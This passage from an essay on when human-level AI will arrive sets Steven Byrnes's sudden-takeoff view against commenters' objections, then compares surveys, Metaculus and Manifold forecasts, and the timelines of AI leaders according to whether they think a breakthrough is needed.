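Steven Byrnes expects a completely different paradigm to produce the first human-level AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that it will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He expects very sudden progress once the new approach begins to work. He thinks it could go from looking irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in at most two years, and perhaps in only days.

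Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. He thinks most of human intelligence comes from one fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Whatever the details, the brain's basic design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. That design evolved on the savannah, and people have used it unmodified to build rockets and run companies. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering. He thinks someone who found the core could train a human-level system with a thousandth of the computing that LLMs were using in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card.

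The suddenness comes from how the two kinds of system learn. An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with Go by playing against itself. For most of that time it would be less useful than existing LLMs, so hardly anyone would pay attention. Byrnes thinks the hard part would be over by the time it could do valuable intellectual work. He puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. He admits that these numbers are guesses.

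A commenter replied that weaker versions of the new approach would come first. Developers would run them on huge clusters long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and would combine them with LLMs and imitation to get results sooner. The commenter also disputed the comparison with Go. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human players, and the commenter estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. The transformer's history favours this view, since it first appeared as a two-point gain on a translation test and then improved for years in public.

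Byrnes also doubts that LLMs will discover the new paradigm. He expects them to help the way search engines and programming libraries do. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis to show that an idea can stay hidden for a long time, even with a million-dollar prize for finding it. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it weakens his example and shows that LLMs can contribute more to discoveries than a search engine does. But unlike a proof, which can be checked line by line, a new learning algorithm may look useless until someone has trained it for weeks.

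In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), Byrnes said that he should never have predicted that LLMs would "plateau", because they could keep improving for years, as chess programs do, without ever matching people in some respects. He also said that, if pressed, he would have to admit that their capabilities had surprised him.

His dates depend on people finding the core of intelligence reasonably soon, which other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* also questioned. One argued that if LLMs fall short, there is no strong reason to expect anything much better within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without success. Another replied that experiments have only recently become affordable. A training run with about as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000, and in five years it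 may cost $30,000. But this commenter didn't think the lower cost alone could justify more than about a 25% chance of a breakthrough within ten years. That equals a steady rate of one breakthrough every 35 years, far slower than Alexander's landmarks suggest.

If Byrnes is right, trends in LLM benchmarks would be a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. A forecaster in 2035 could see LLMs still struggling with the same few things, conclude that human-level AI was decades away, and be proven wrong within two years.

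### What surveys and markets expect

People who answer surveys or post on forecasting sites give a date directly, so their answers already include whatever they believe about breakthroughs. Those answers differ widely. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' combined answer gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people can also do every occupation, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a real difference in difficulty. The AI Futures forecasters see results like this as a sign that most respondents hadn't thought much about the question.

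Forecasting sites give much earlier dates. At the end of 2025, a forecast combining Metaculus and Manifold questions gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few specific tests, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which also has to handle robotics. The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey were much closer to those of AI Impacts.

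| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, late 2025 | AGI, by several definitions | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
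| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting events, so their agreement with the experts makes the experts' forecast somewhat more credible. But the institute's test is stricter than those on Metaculus, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Impacts survey predates reasoning models. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part and may be more enthusiastic about AI than most people. The recent forecasts span about two decades, partly because the definitions differ.

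None of these surveys shows how much the need for a breakthrough would delay AGI, because none pairs the two questions. A survey could easily do so by asking the same people when they expect AGI, when they would expect it if current methods were enough, and when they would expect it if those methods weren't. The difference between the last two dates would be the delay they expect.

### Do people who expect a breakthrough give later dates?

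For now, the nearest substitute is to compare individual forecasts. Amodei and Brockman, who think current methods may be enough, expect something like human-level AI by about 2027 to 2029. Khoja thinks human-level AI needs one standard breakthrough and gives even odds of reaching it by the end of 2028. Hassabis, who expects it to need one or two larger breakthroughs, usually says around 2030. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person between 2030 and 2045, and Byrnes expects a new paradigm between 2030 and 2050. LeCun hopes at best to be convinced within five years that researchers are on a good path.

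Forecast dates for human-level AI get later as the missing advance gets larger. But needing a standard breakthrough, rather than nothing new, adds a year or so at most, which is about what the calculation with one missing breakthrough gave. The dates are later by a decade or more only among people who think a different kind of learning is needed, and even then most ranges begin around 2030.

This is a handful of people, most of whom run AI companies or have staked their careers on a particular approach. They define AGI differently, and Hassabis's definition is far more demanding than Khoja's. Their timelines may also have influenced their views on whether a breakthrough is needed, since someone who already feels that AGI is far off will probably look for something that today's models lack.

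There are exceptions in both directions. Karpathy expects AGI to take about a decade, largely because he thinks the ordinary engineering will be slow. Lifland's model extends trends and has no separate term for a missing breakthrough, yet his median for automating a company's programmers is mid-2032, more than three years later than Khoja's date for AGI, a forecast that assumes a breakthrough is needed. The three disagree mainly about how fast everything other than a breakthrough will go.
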